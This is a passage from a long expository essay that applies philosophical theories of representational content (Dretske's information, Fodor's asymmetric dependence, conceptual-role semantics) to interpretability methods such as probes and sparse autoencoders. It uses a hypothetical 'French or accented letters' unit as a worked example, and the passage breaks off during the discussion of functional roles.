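# What makes a neural network feature represent something: theories of representational content applied to interpretability

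## The question and the background it needs

The content of a representation is what it is about. The belief that today is Tuesday is about the day of the week, and the firing of certain cells in a rat's hippocampus is about where the rat is. Philosophers have worked for decades on what makes an internal state about one thing rather than another, and Shea (2018) says in *Representation in Cognitive Science* that there is still no agreed answer. Some explain content by what causes a state or correlates with it, some by the state's relations with other internal states, and some by what evolution or learning selected it to do. Others think content depends partly on how an observer finds it useful to describe the system.

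The same question now comes up about artificial neural networks. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain how a trained network produces its outputs by examining what happens inside it. Researchers often report that something in a network represents French text, a square on a game board, or the truth of a statement. The field uses these reports to explain what networks do, and people want to build on them. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) discusses the hope of detecting lies by comparing a model's outputs with its internal "beliefs". Such a detector works only if the internal state it monitors represents truth rather than, say, whether the sentence contains a negation. The two can be hard to tell apart, and it's not obvious what would count as doing so.

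### From tokens to activation vectors

Most of the networks in question are language models, and the dominant design for these is the transformer. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner 2026) describes how it works. The model first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "it" is the same wherever "it" occurs. The vectors then pass through a series of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention updates every token's vector with a weighted mixture of information from other tokens, giving more weight to those that are more relevant in context. In "The student chose the class because it was easy", attention can bring information about "class" into the vector for "it". Layers also contain neurons, each of which computes a weighted sum of its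 inputs and passes the result through a simple function.

After the last layer, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Given "To be or not to", a good model puts most of the probability on "be". Training adjusts the weights (the numbers by which the network multiplies its inputs) over a vast quantity of text, so that the tokens that come next in the text get more probability. Chatbot developers then train the model further on example conversations and human preferences.

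An activation vector is the list of numbers that the network computes at one layer for one token. A passage of a thousand tokens in a forty-layer model yields forty thousand vectors. No engineer decided what any of the numbers should stand for, so if they stand for anything, researchers have to find out what.

The obvious place to start is the single neuron, and it often disappoints. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, describe neurons that respond to several unrelated things, such as pictures of cats and pictures of cars. One explanation, the superposition hypothesis, is that a network has to keep track of many more things than it has neurons, and so uses directions in the space of activation vectors. A direction *d* in a space of *n* numbers is itself a list of *n* numbers, scaled to length one. The strength of an activation vector *h* along it is

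*h* · *d* = *h*₁*d*₁ + *h*₂*d*₂ + … + *h*ₙ*d*ₙ.

For example, the vector (3, 4) has strength 5 along the direction (0.6, 0.8). A neuron is the special case where *d* has a 1 in one place and 0 everywhere else. An *n*-dimensional space has room for only *n* exactly perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with *n*, so a network can use more feature directions than it has dimensions. These directions interfere with one another, because a strong value along one also produces small values along others that are not exactly perpendicular to it.

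### Probes, sparse autoencoders and interventions

A probe is a small classifier that learns to predict a property of the input from activation vectors. To look for French, a researcher labels passages as French or not, records their vectors, trains the probe on some of the passages and tests it on the rest. *Conditional probing* (2021) formalizes this as choosing a family of functions from vectors to probabilities over the labels, then training to pick one member of it. If the family is linear, the result is a direction and a threshold. The choice of family matters because a powerful enough probe can compute things that the network never does.

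A sparse autoencoder (SAE) needs no labels. It's a second, smaller-purpose network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + … + *f*ₘ*d*ₘ,

where *b* is a constant vector, *m* is usually much larger than *n*, and all but a few of the strengths *f* are zero for any given token. The Transformer Circuits Thread, where the AI company Anthropic publishes much of its interpretability work, gives the training objective as a sum of two costs. One is the error in the reconstruction and the other is a penalty on the total size of the strengths, which pushes most of them to zero. Each learned direction is a latent. In Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity*, researchers decomposed a layer of 512 neurons into more than 4,000 of them. An SAE supplies directions without descriptions. A person, or nowadays another language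 model, looks at the passages where a latent is active and writes a label for it.

Both methods start from correlations. As Millière and Buckner point out, being able to decode information from a model's activations shows that the information is there, but not whether the model relies on it. To test that, researchers change activations while the network runs. They can remove an activation (ablation), replace it with its value from a different input (patching), or add to it (steering). In one experiment that Millière and Buckner cite, erasing information about grammatical number from a model's activations made the model worse at subject-verb agreement. This is much stronger evidence that the model was using the information than any probe could give.

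### "Feature" means two things

Interpretability researchers use the word "feature" for two things that philosophers distinguish. The *vehicle* is the internal item that represents something, such as a neuron, a direction or a pattern of activations. The *content* is the object, property or condition that the vehicle is about. On a paper map, the lines of ink are vehicles, and the streets they represent are their content.

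In his post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, the philosopher Iwan Williams collects examples of "feature" shifting between something inside a network and something the network represents. Olah and colleagues, in a 2020 paper on image classifiers, write that "Features are connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside the network. But the same paper describes neurons that recognise "dog related features, including heads", and dogs' heads are outside the network. Elhage and colleagues (2022) mostly use the word for things a network represents, such as the colour red or a dog's snout, but occasionally for directions in its activation space. The review by Bereska and Gavves defines features as the basic units of a network's representations, but also describes them as measurable properties of a phenomenon.

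Usually this is harmless, because everyone can tell from context what is meant. It gets less harmless when somebody finds a vehicle and reports a content. An SAE with 4,000 latents has delivered 4,000 candidate vehicles. Several of them might share a content, some might have none that anyone can state, and the SAE's training objective is indifferent to all of this. (Nor do vehicles have to be neurons or directions. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses an earlier suggestion of Shea's on which they are something like regions of the space.)

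### Two uses of "representation"

The word "representation" has a similar problem. In machine learning it often covers any vector that a network computes from its input. *Conditional probing* is typical in treating a representation as the result of applying some fixed function to the text. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, quotes the philosopher William Ramsey's complaint that if every causal step between input and output is a representation, then the theory that minds work by representing things reduces to the theory that something happens inside them.

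Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out in *Use and usability* that the loose use of "represent", which requires only that a state carry information, lets engineers compare encodings (for how cleanly they separate different factors, for example) without first settling a philosophical dispute. But they also note that in this sense a person's heart rate represents how excited she is, and that the loose use can't explain some errors. If someone puts on prism glasses that flip her view, she may reach to the left for a cup on her right. The natural explanation is that her visual system misrepresents where the cup is. Yet her visual states carry just as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so information alone can't supply that explanation.

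The stricter use reserves "representation" for items that explain behaviour by standing in for something. Yetman offers four conditions that are jointly sufficient for an internal state R of a system to represent some feature *z*: R carries information about *z*; the system can exploit that information; exploiting it enables the system to behave robustly with respect to *z*; and R plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the streets and about which inks the printer had in stock. Its owner uses the street information to find her way, but nothing she does depends on the ink, so the map represents only the streets. If she could use the map only to mop up spilled milk, it would still carry information about the streets, but she could not exploit it.

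Evidence for representation in the loose sense can be mistaken for evidence in the strict sense. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, find this mistake in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Large models of different kinds increasingly treat the same inputs as similar, and Huh and colleagues suggested in 2024 that this is because the models are all approximating one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that agreement about similarity doesn't determine what any of the models' internal states are about. This seems right, and it applies to more modest claims too. "This unit represents French" is easy to establish if it means that one can predict French from the unit to some extent. The claim needs much more support if it is meant to help explain what the network is doing.

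### What a theory of content has to do

A theory of content is a general account of what gives a vehicle its content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) separates the question of what makes a state a representation at all from the question of what makes it represent one thing rather than another. Shea thinks one account should answer both. Either way, there is fair agreement about what the account has to do.

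A theory of content has to determine which of several rival contents a state has, at least as precisely as the explanation at hand requires. This is difficult. When someone sees a dog, is her state about the dog or the pattern of light on her retina? The dog is also brown, furry and medium-sized, so which of those properties is the state about? What rules out a disjunction, such as "a dog, or a shaggy sheep at an odd angle in poor light"?

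The disjunction is the most serious problem because it leaves no room for error, which a theory of content must also allow. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a simple case. Suppose that a state represents whatever causes it. Joan has a state that cats usually cause, and one day a small fox causes it. She seems to have mistaken a fox for a cat. But the fox is now among the causes, so by this theory the state's content was "a cat or a small fox" all along, and Joan is right. The same reasoning makes every other apparent mistake correct. Jerry Fodor, the philosopher who pressed this difficulty in the 1980s, called it the disjunction problem.

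Content also has to explain something. If the cells in a rat's hippocampus misrepresent its position, the rat sets off in the wrong direction and misses the food. Shea takes this link between correct representation and success to be central. Yetman thinks the link is too tight, since someone who holds a good map the wrong way round will reliably get lost, and it's still a map. Yetman has a point about that case, but it seems to do little to weaken the general requirement that content explain something, because explaining where the lost person ends up still requires mentioning what the map represents as well as how she misused it.

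And the theory can't assume any meaning at the start. The word "cat" is about cats because people who use it think about cats. One can't go on to explain the thoughts the same way, on pain of a regress, so at some point content has to come from ingredients that have none, such as correlations, causes, structure or a history of selection. With networks the temptation is to let the label do the work. If a latent is about French because a researcher wrote "French text" next to it, the explanation has borrowed the researcher's grasp of French. (Some philosophers are willing to accept something close to this, but it is a substantial concession.)

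Martínez (2025), in *Mental Representation*, lists a few more constraints. States can be about things that don't exist, like tree spirits. Representation is also asymmetric, unlike correlation. Smoke is as good a sign of fire as fire is of smoke, but a map of Toronto represents Toronto and Toronto doesn't represent the map.

### French or accented letters

These requirements can conflict. Suppose a researcher runs 1,000 passages through a language model and records whether a certain unit fires on each, meaning that its activation passes some threshold. One hundred passages are in French, and 90 of those contain accented letters such as é or ç. Of the other 900, 45 contain accented letters (some are in Spanish or Portuguese, say).

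| Passages | Number | Unit fires on |
|---|---|---|
| French, with accented letters | 90 | 89 |
| French, without accented letters | 10 | 1 |
| Not French, with accented letters | 45 | 45 |
| Not French, without accented letters | 855 | 0 |

The unit fires on 90% of the French passages and 5% of the rest. Someone who saw only those two percentages would probably label it "French text". But accents predict its firing much better, since it fires on 134 of the 135 passages with accents and on 1 of the 865 without. On the other hand, later layers of the model use its firing to raise the probability of French words.

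Units roughly like this exist. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reports neurons in the small model Pythia-70M that are specific to the language of the text, and *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) includes a neuron labelled "French connectors or conjunctions". Units can also have competing automatic labels. Neuronpedia, a public catalogue of SAE latents, includes a GPT-2 small latent that one labelling model described as "Arabic characters" and another as mixed characters and symbols that might point to a fault in the text's encoding.

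How often the invented unit is wrong depends on what it represents. If its content is "this is French", it is wrong about 55 passages, because it fires on 45 that aren't French and stays silent on 10 that are. If its content is "there are accented letters here", it is wrong about 2. If its content is "this is French or has accented letters", it is never wrong when it fires, though it misses 10. Choosing the content with the fewest errors would favor a sufficiently contrived condition (accented letters, minus the one passage where the unit stayed silent, plus the one unaccented passage where it fired). That condition gets the errors down to zero, so the unit could not misrepresent anything in the sample.

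The unit's effects don't obviously settle what it represents either. Suppose the unit fires on a Spanish passage and the later layers wrongly make French words more probable. The unit may have misrepresented the passage as French. Or it may have correctly represented accented letters, and the later layers responded in a way that usually improves the prediction but this time made it worse. The activations, the weights and the bad prediction are the same under both descriptions.

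## Informational and causal theories: content as what a unit responds to

The simplest proposal is that the unit in the table represents whatever makes it fire. An older idea was that a representation resembles what it represents, but resemblance is symmetric and representation isn't, as Fodor (1984) points out in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style*. A thought about a particular tiger is also about that tiger alone, however many others look just like it. Causation does better here, because if one tiger left the prints in the mud, another didn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the current interest in such theories largely to a 1977 paper by Dennis Stampe, and gives the example of a photograph of one of two identical twins. The photograph is of Judy rather than Trudy because Judy helped to cause it, even if it looks nothing like her.

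A closely related proposal is that a state represents whatever it is a reliable sign of, whether or not that thing causes it. Fred Dretske developed this version in the most detail, and it comes closest to what interpretability researchers measure.

### Information that makes a condition certain

Dretske's *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information* (1983), a summary of his 1981 book, defines information in terms of conditional probability. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if the probability that *s* is *F* is 1 given *r* and *k*, but less than 1 given *k* alone, where *k* is what the receiver already knows about the possibilities. So a fuel gauge carries the information that there is petrol in the tank only if its reading rules out an empty tank. The connection between the signal and what it carries information about must also be lawful. A thermometer that reads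 72°F carries information about the room it hangs in, but not about another room that happens to be equally warm.

The probability has to be 1 because a lower threshold, such as 0.9, would cause three problems. First, a signal could make it 0.91 probable that a passage is French and 0.91 probable that it's about food, and so carry both pieces of information. Yet it might not carry the information that it's a French passage about food, since the two together might be less than 0.9 probable. Second, information could be lost along a chain, since C can make B 0.91 probable and B can make A 0.91 probable while C leaves A below 0.9. Third, a lower threshold would break the link between information and knowledge. Someone who draws a ball blind from a bag of 94 red balls and 6 white ones doesn't know that it's red, even though the probability is 0.94.

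By this standard the French unit carries rather little. It fires on 135 passages, of which 90 are French and 134 have accented letters, so its firing makes French 0.67 probable and accented letters 0.99 probable. The condition that gets to 1 is "French or has accented letters", which nobody would have written down as a label. (These are frequencies in a sample, and Dretske's definition concerns lawful dependence, but take them as a guide to it.)

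Dretske answers the objection that nothing is ever certain by arguing that the flow of information presupposes stable background conditions, which he calls channel conditions. The spring in a voltmeter could weaken, or a prankster could interfere with it, but the mere possibility of such changes doesn't stop the voltmeter from carrying information, since otherwise no instrument would carry any. If the single firing on an unaccented passage was a malfunction of this kind, the unit does carry the information that there are accented letters.

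The same move can also produce a different answer, even though nothing in the network has changed. Suppose the model only ever receives French and unaccented English. Then the 45 accented passages in other languages drop out, and the unit fires on 90 passages, all of them French and 89 of them accented. Its firing now makes it certain that a passage is French, but only nearly certain that it contains accented letters. Dretske concedes "a certain arbitrary or pragmatic element" in deciding what to hold fixed, and replies that our ordinary notion of knowledge contains the same element. This seems fair as a point about knowledge, but it's less helpful for finding out what a unit represents in a model that anyone can send Portuguese text.

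In *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske, Suppes objects to the requirement of certainty but doesn't consider the objection fatal to the general plan. Others require only that a signal raise the probability of a condition. This report uses "carrying information" in that sense, which allows one to ask how much information a signal carries.

### Counting bits

The usual measure is mutual information. Let *Z* be a condition, such as the passage's being French, and let *h* be the unit's state. The entropy H(*Z*) measures, in bits, how uncertain one is about *Z* before looking at the unit, and H(*Z*|*h*) measures how uncertain one remains, on average, after looking. The mutual information is the difference:

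I(*Z*;*h*) = H(*Z*) − H(*Z*|*h*).

One passage in ten is French, so

H(*Z*) = −0.1 log₂ 0.1 − 0.9 log₂ 0.9 ≈ 0.469.

When the unit fires, two thirds of the passages are French, which leaves 0.918 bits of uncertainty. When it's silent, only 10 of 865 are, which leaves 0.091. Weighting these by how often each happens gives

H(*Z*|*h*) ≈ 0.135 × 0.918 + 0.865 × 0.091 ≈ 0.203,

and so the unit carries about 0.27 bits about French. The same calculation for accented letters starts from 0.571 bits, of which 0.020 remain, so the unit carries about 0.55 bits about accents.

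Dretske would object to concluding that the unit represents accented letters, because an amount of information isn't a content. One can average how much two messages tell someone, but one can't average the news that his grandmother had a stroke and the news that his daughter is getting married. The amount might still serve as a guide if we choose the content about which the unit carries the most information. The table below shows the results of that rule and two similar ones, with some further conditions added. The last row is the contrived condition from the previous section (accented letters, with two passages swapped to match the unit's behaviour).

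| Condition | Chance of the condition, given firing | Chance of firing, given the condition | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 0.67 | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| Accented letters | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.55 |
| French or accented letters | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.52 |
| Accented letters but not French | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| Contrived condition | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.57 |

The condition "accented letters" doesn't score highest in any column. The first column favours conditions broad enough to include every firing. The second favours narrow ones, since any class containing only cases where the unit fired scores 1. Mutual information can't exceed the unit's own entropy, here 0.571 bits, and it reaches that limit when the condition determines whether the unit fires. The highest-scoring condition is therefore always some redescription of the unit's own behaviour. "Accented letters" scores highest only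 if somebody has already restricted the list to sensible conditions.

The figures also depend on the mix of test passages. With 500 French passages and 500 others, and firing rates within each group unchanged, the information about French rises from 0.27 bits to 0.62. Mutual information is also symmetric, unlike representation. The unit carries exactly as much information about accents as accents carry about the unit.

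Robert Rupert's Best Test Theory (1999) does restrict the list. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it holds that a mental symbol refers to the natural kind whose members are most efficient at causing it. This is roughly the second rule, applied only to natural kinds such as dogs and water. It rules out the contrived condition, but unfortunately it probably also rules out French text and most of what interpretability researchers look for.

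Another standard complaint is that a signal carries too much information to single out one content. A signal that a figure is a square also carries the information that it's a rectangle and that it isn't a circle. If the sound of a doorbell carries the information that the bell is ringing, it also carries the information that someone has pressed the button. Large networks add accidental correlations to these lawful ones. Landau and Keren report a 2026 proof by Gröger and colleagues that the number of possible spurious correlations between activations and a target property grows with model size. Anyone who ranks many units by mutual information should therefore expect some high scores to be spurious.

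Dretske accepts most of this. He thinks that information existed before minds did, and that voltmeters have it too. He focuses on how a system encodes it. A photograph of an apple carries the information that it's an apple along with its colour, its size and the orange next to it, whereas the sentence "That is an apple" leaves the rest out. On his view, recognition begins only when a system discards information. This is a reason to care about individual units. If a probe can detect French from a whole activation vector, the vector may hold that information as the photograph does, mixed in with everything else about the passage. A unit that fired on French whatever the topic, length or style would be much more like the sentence.

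### The disjunction problem

None of this allows for error, which was the problem with Joan and the fox. Fodor argues that if a state *R* has the content *S* because *S* causes it, then *R* is true whenever it has that content. *S* must have been the case to cause *R*, and *R* is true if *S* is the case. The conditions for representing something are therefore the same as the conditions for representing it correctly.

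If a unit's content is whatever causes it to fire, then a unit we took to represent French makes no mistake when it fires on a Spanish recipe. Accented Spanish is among its causes, so its content is "French or accented Spanish". Defining content by information instead of causes doesn't help, because a correlation can be weak but not mistaken. Dretske agrees that false information isn't a kind of information, just as a decoy duck isn't a kind of duck.

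A causal theorist therefore needs a principle that picks out which causes fix the content without relying on what the state means. The usual example of a cause that shouldn't count is a fox seen in bad light and mistaken for a dog. Drugs and electrodes also produce brain states, and so does a question like "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?", which makes people think of dogs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that the question case is a little different, because nobody who thinks of dogs on hearing it has a false belief. Language models must have many such cases. An English sentence about Lyon might cause a French unit to fire, but it would be strange to say that the network has mistaken the sentence for French.

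### Which causes count

Stampe suggested counting only the causes that operate in normal conditions. Twelve rings in a stump mean that the tree was twelve years old, provided that no season was so bad that the tree failed to add a ring. Likewise, a state might mean *dog* because dogs cause it in good light, at a reasonable distance, with nothing in the way. Fodor asks why it doesn't then mean *dog in good light*, and why it should keep the same meaning in bad light, where both dogs and foxes cause it. Under Stampe's proposal, the French unit's firings on corrupted files wouldn't count. But the proposal wouldn't make the unit mean French rather than accented letters, since Spanish is normal input for a model trained on it.

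Dretske uses learning to explain how a representation can be false. Blue ink on a map means water because map-makers use it to carry that information, and it still means water where a careless map-maker has put it in the wrong place. Neural structures get a similar role when someone learns a concept. A child sees birds and other things, with feedback, until some structure in her head responds to the information that a thing is a bird. If an airplane later sets it off, the structure falsely represents the airplane as a bird.

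But every sample of water the child saw also contained oxygen, so why isn't her new concept *oxygen*? Dretske's answer is to test her on rust and air, which also contain oxygen. If she doesn't respond, she hadn't become sensitive to oxygen. The table lets us run the same test on the French unit, because it separates French from accents. The unit fires on all 45 passages with accents but no French, and on 1 of the 10 with French but no accents, so by Dretske's test it has learned accented letters.

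According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Fodor had two objections to the learning period. The first is that there's no principled moment when learning stops. The second is that a fox would have set off the pupil's *dog* state if she had met one the day before her learning period ended, so we could equally say that she learned *dog or fox*. (Replying that her teacher meant dogs relies on the teacher's thoughts, whose content also needs explaining.) The first objection seems weaker against networks than against children, because there usually is a date after which nobody changes the weights. The second is stronger against networks, because no teacher kept Spanish away from the unit while it was forming, so it presumably responded to Spanish accents all through training. Other philosophers keep Dretske's idea that a state's history gives it a function, but say the function comes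 from selection rather than teaching.

Fodor's own solution, which he developed after 1984, is asymmetric dependence. His thought is that foxes cause the *dog* state only because dogs do, while dogs would go on causing it even if foxes didn't. A state means *dog* if:

1. it's a law that dogs cause the state;
2. anything else that causes it does so only because dogs do, and dogs don't cause it because the other thing does;
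3. this dependence holds at a single time, rather than between an earlier time and a later one.

To apply this to the French unit, we ask what would happen if certain connections broke. Suppose the unit stopped responding to accented letters. It would then stop firing on Spanish, and on nearly all French too if accents were triggering that response. A researcher can easily check this by removing the accents from the French passages. Now suppose instead that French stopped activating the unit because French spelling had dropped its accents. The unit would still fire on Spanish. The response to French therefore depends on the response to accents, but not the reverse, so the unit's content is "accented letters".

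Another counterfactual also suggests that the unit represents French. If the training text had contained no French, such a unit might never have formed. Condition 3 excludes this sort of dependence. Fodor needs the exclusion because of cases like Pavlov's dog, which salivates at the bell only because it once salivated at food, although its salivation doesn't mean *food*. For Fodor, then, the right experiment is to change the network as it is now, not to retrain it without French. The choice of change matters a lot, because a researcher can't remove just the response to French and leave everything else alone.

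Interventions pose a more awkward problem for the theory. Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa objected that an electrode could set off the *dog* state whether or not dogs could. This is mostly hypothetical for brains but routine in experiments on networks. Steering adds to the unit's activation directly, and would do so even if French or accented text had never affected it. If steering counts as a cause, condition 2 fails for every unit. Restricting the condition to what *actually* causes the state would wrongly imply that a unit has content only until somebody steers it. Excluding artificial interventions as abnormal seems more sensible, but it brings back Stampe's normal conditions and the objections to them.

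### The links in between

Fodor's test also tends to move a unit's content from features of the text to steps in the model's own processing. Accented letters affect the unit only through the tokens into which the model cuts the text. If the tokenizer changes so that é arrives as a different token, the letter no longer affects the unit in the same way, but the old token still does. By the same reasoning as before, the content is then the token, and next perhaps a pattern in the previous layer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy makes this objection using dogs and the images they cast on the retina. If there are many such images, none of them is indispensable, but then there is no single law on which all the others depend, and the state may have no content at all.

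The best reason to say that a unit represents something beyond particular tokens is that many different inputs carrying the same information activate it. Dretske remarks that indefinitely many sensory inputs can have the same effect on someone while sharing no physical property, so that the only way to state the regularity is in terms of the information they all carry. Suppose a unit fires on French because of accents in one passage, short words like *est* in another and typical word endings in a third. Its behaviour is explained by the passages being in French, not by any one token. A unit with one main trigger gets the narrower content. This seems like the right way to treat the two cases, but it requires more than counting causes, and a theory that groups many triggers under one content may also count mistakes as part of that content. Roche and Sober, in *Disjunction and Distality*, call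 solving both problems "the hard problem" for purely probabilistic causal theories. Whether a language model's features ever represent the world beyond the text is a further question.

### Units that respond to several things

Polysemantic units, which respond to several unrelated things, are a clear example of the disjunction problem. Suppose a neuron in an image classifier fires on 90 of 100 pictures of cats, 90 of 100 pictures of cars, and none of 800 others. It could represent "cat or car", or it could represent cats and fire on cars by mistake.

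None of these theories supports the second answer. When the neuron fires, the probability of a cat is 0.5 and the probability of a cat or a car is 1. A car in daylight isn't abnormal, and if the training set included cars, the neuron learned to respond to them too. Cars would still activate it if cats no longer did, so by Fodor's test its response to cars doesn't depend on its response to cats. The remaining answer, "cat or car", sounds odd but isn't obviously wrong. The disjunction problem arises in Joan's case because we have independent reason to think she mistook the fox for a cat, but we have no such reason to think the neuron's response to cars is an error.

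The better objection to giving the neuron the content "cat or car" is that this explains little. If the classifier labels cats and cars correctly, later layers must be using other neurons to distinguish them. Under the superposition hypothesis, this neuron contributes to two directions, one for cats and one for cars. It may then have no content of its own, just as the letter *a* has none in "cat" and "car". Most interpretability researchers respond to polysemantic neurons in roughly this way, by looking for another vehicle of content.

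Directions have a milder version of the same problem because they interfere with each other, so a car may weakly activate the cat direction. It's natural to call this noise, or a small error about cats. The Best Test Theory, leaving aside its restriction to natural kinds, supports this, since cats activate the direction much more efficiently than cars do. Fodor's theory doesn't, because the interference comes from the angle between the car and cat directions. It would remain even if cats no longer activated the cat direction, so the weak response to cars doesn't depend on the response to cats. A causal theorist who wants to call the response to cars an error has to appeal to its strength, or to what later layers do with it.

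### What labels and probes take for granted

Someone who labels a sparse autoencoder latent by reading the passages on which it is most active assumes that its content is whatever activates it most strongly. This is a causal theory close to Rupert's. But Rupert measures how often members of a kind set off the symbol out of all the times they were present, whereas a list of top passages includes only cases where the latent was active. Two thirds of the passages that set off the French unit are French, and a labeller who read a dozen of them might well write "French text". She would never see the nine unaccented French passages that did not activate it, which are the evidence against that label. A labeller who uses only the strongest activations also assumes that the weaker ones are about the same thing.

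Probing rests on an informational theory. Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) make this connection explicit in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, following an argument by Jacqueline Harding. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a small model that Li and colleagues trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the board or the rules. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or blank with an error rate of 1.7%. If representing something means carrying information about it, this is very good evidence that the model represents the board.

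What information activations carry depends on what the receiver already knows, which Dretske's definition includes as *k*. If I know that your knight moved to one of two squares, learning that it isn't on the first tells me that it's on the second. Someone without that prior knowledge can't infer this. A probe is a receiver too. Goldstein and Levinstein's 2024 preprint describes a probe that has learned the rules of Othello during its own training, reads only the list of moves from the activations, and computes the board from them. The board would then be decodable from a model that didn't represent it. Goldstein and Levinstein therefore also require, following another of Fodor's conditions, that the states a probe finds cause the model's outputs.

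Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, reserves the word "representation" for things that stand for something else, so not every pattern of activity counts. He isn't especially strict about this, since he thinks a thermostat plausibly represents the temperature. But he raises a problem that better probes for single concepts wouldn't solve. If the units for *kill* and *humans* are both active, the model could be representing "Kill humans" or "Don't kill humans", and knowing what each unit responds to doesn't tell you which.

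## Functional-role and structural theories: content from relations among internal states

To tell "Kill humans" from "Don't kill humans", one would have to know how the active units combine and what the network does as a result. Functional-role and structural theories explain all content this way. They hold that a state is about French or negation because of how it relates to other states, and that its outside causes are at most part of the explanation.

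### The role of a concept

The best-known version, called conceptual-role or functional-role semantics, holds that what a representation means depends on its role in someone's mental life, such as how it figures in perceiving, reasoning and deciding what to do. Block (1997), in *Semantics, Conceptual Role*, presents this as an extension of the idea that a word's meaning is its use. The extension includes the use of symbols inside a brain or a computer, and it counts what a state would do in other circumstances as well as what it actually does.

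Functional-role theories are most useful for concepts that causal theories handle badly, such as "and". Nothing in the environment causes a thought of "and" in the way that cats cause thoughts of cats. Harman (1987), in *(Nonsolipsistic) Conceptual Role Semantics*, explains what makes a concept *C* the concept of conjunction by its role in inference. *C* combines two thoughts *P* and *Q* into a third, *C*(*P*, *Q*), such that *P* and *Q* together obviously imply *C*(*P*, *Q*), and *C*(*P*, *Q*) obviously implies each of them. Block's other main example is Newtonian mechanics, where students learn "force", "mass" and "momentum" together by solving problems, rather than from definitions of each term that avoid the others.

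Harman gives roles to concepts rather than to whole thoughts. The belief that you have bathed in Coca-Cola would have a definite content, but it has no regular role in anyone's thinking. Its content comes from the regular roles of the concepts in it. *Functional Role Semantics and Reflective Equilibrium* notes that Block's definition, on one reading, applies to whole thoughts. Harman's version suits networks better, because the activation vector for a particular passage may never occur again, whereas a single unit takes part in many computations.

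The standard objection is that two states can have the same role inside the head and still be about different things. In 1975 Hilary Putnam imagined a Twin Earth that is just like Earth except that another substance, XYZ, takes the place of water. Someone on Earth and her double on Twin Earth have states with identical internal roles, yet arguably she thinks about water and her double thinks about XYZ. Harman's answer is that roles extend into the world and include relations to the actual liquid in the lakes. Block calls these long-arm roles. Other philosophers keep to short-arm roles, which stop at the sense organs and muscles, and add a second factor that fixes reference, perhaps a causal one. On this two-factor view, "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies" have the same external factor, since they are about the same man, and different internal ones. (Block has also argued that the two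 views don't differ in substance.)

Even if reference makes a thought true or false, the internal factor is often the better guide to behaviour. Block (1986), in *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology*, considers two people who each think "I am in danger of being run over". They are thinking about different people, but both jump aside. If Block believes he is Napoleon and thinks "Ned Block is in danger of being run over", he is thinking about himself but may well stay where he is. In a language model, the short-arm role runs from input tokens to output probabilities, and researchers can record all of it.

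### Roles in language models

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, apply the view to language models. They reply to the argument that a system trained only on text can't have meanings because it has no contact with the things words refer to. Piantadosi and Hill doubt that reference is what gives most words their meaning. People understand "postage stamp" without having considered every possible stamp, such as one made of glass, one larger than a house, or one that exists only online. What they know is roughly that you pay for a stamp and attach it to a letter so that someone will deliver it. When credit cards appeared, people immediately knew they could be used to buy stamps. On their account, reference is an optional part of a word's role that matters for some concepts and not for others.

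Piantadosi and Hill (2022) think a model can learn conceptual roles from text because human conceptual roles produced the text, just as one can work out a theory of gravity from the moon's movements because gravity produces them. Whether a given model has learned these roles depends on how its internal states relate to one another, and nobody can determine this from the architecture, training data or training objective.

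That last point seems right, but it counts against much of their own evidence, which consists of models doing well on tasks. They also cite findings about geometry, for example that a model's vectors for colour words are arranged roughly as the colours are. This evidence is closer to what they need, but a role consists largely of effects, and two vectors can be near each other without either affecting anything.

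Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, places Piantadosi and Hill with those who grant language models only meanings that consist in relations between expressions, and Ellie Pavlick with those who think that the structure of a model's representations also gives it at least a latent form of reference. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment on GPT-3 by Roma Patel and Pavlick that shows why one might hold the second view. The prompts contained grids of 0s with a single 1, and gave the direction in which the 1 lay. After examples of only northerly and easterly positions, the model gave correct answers for southerly and westerly ones. It also did so when the researchers rotated the grids so that the words no longer matched the usual layout. With colours, examples that paired numerical codes with names for reds were enough for the model to name blues. The natural interpretation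 is that GPT-3 already had the relations among the directions and needed the examples only to attach them to the grid. But Patel and Pavlick looked at answers rather than activations, so the experiment doesn't identify any internal item that has the relevant role.

### The role of the French unit

A single unit's role consists of what raises its activation, what its activation raises or lowers in later layers and in the output, and which other active units change those effects. Some effects don't belong in the role. Block, for example, excludes the improvement in immunity that happy thoughts might cause. Transformers have a plausible equivalent. Most of them rescale each activation vector to a standard size before a layer processes it, so a strongly active unit slightly weakens everything else in the vector, whatever the unit represents.

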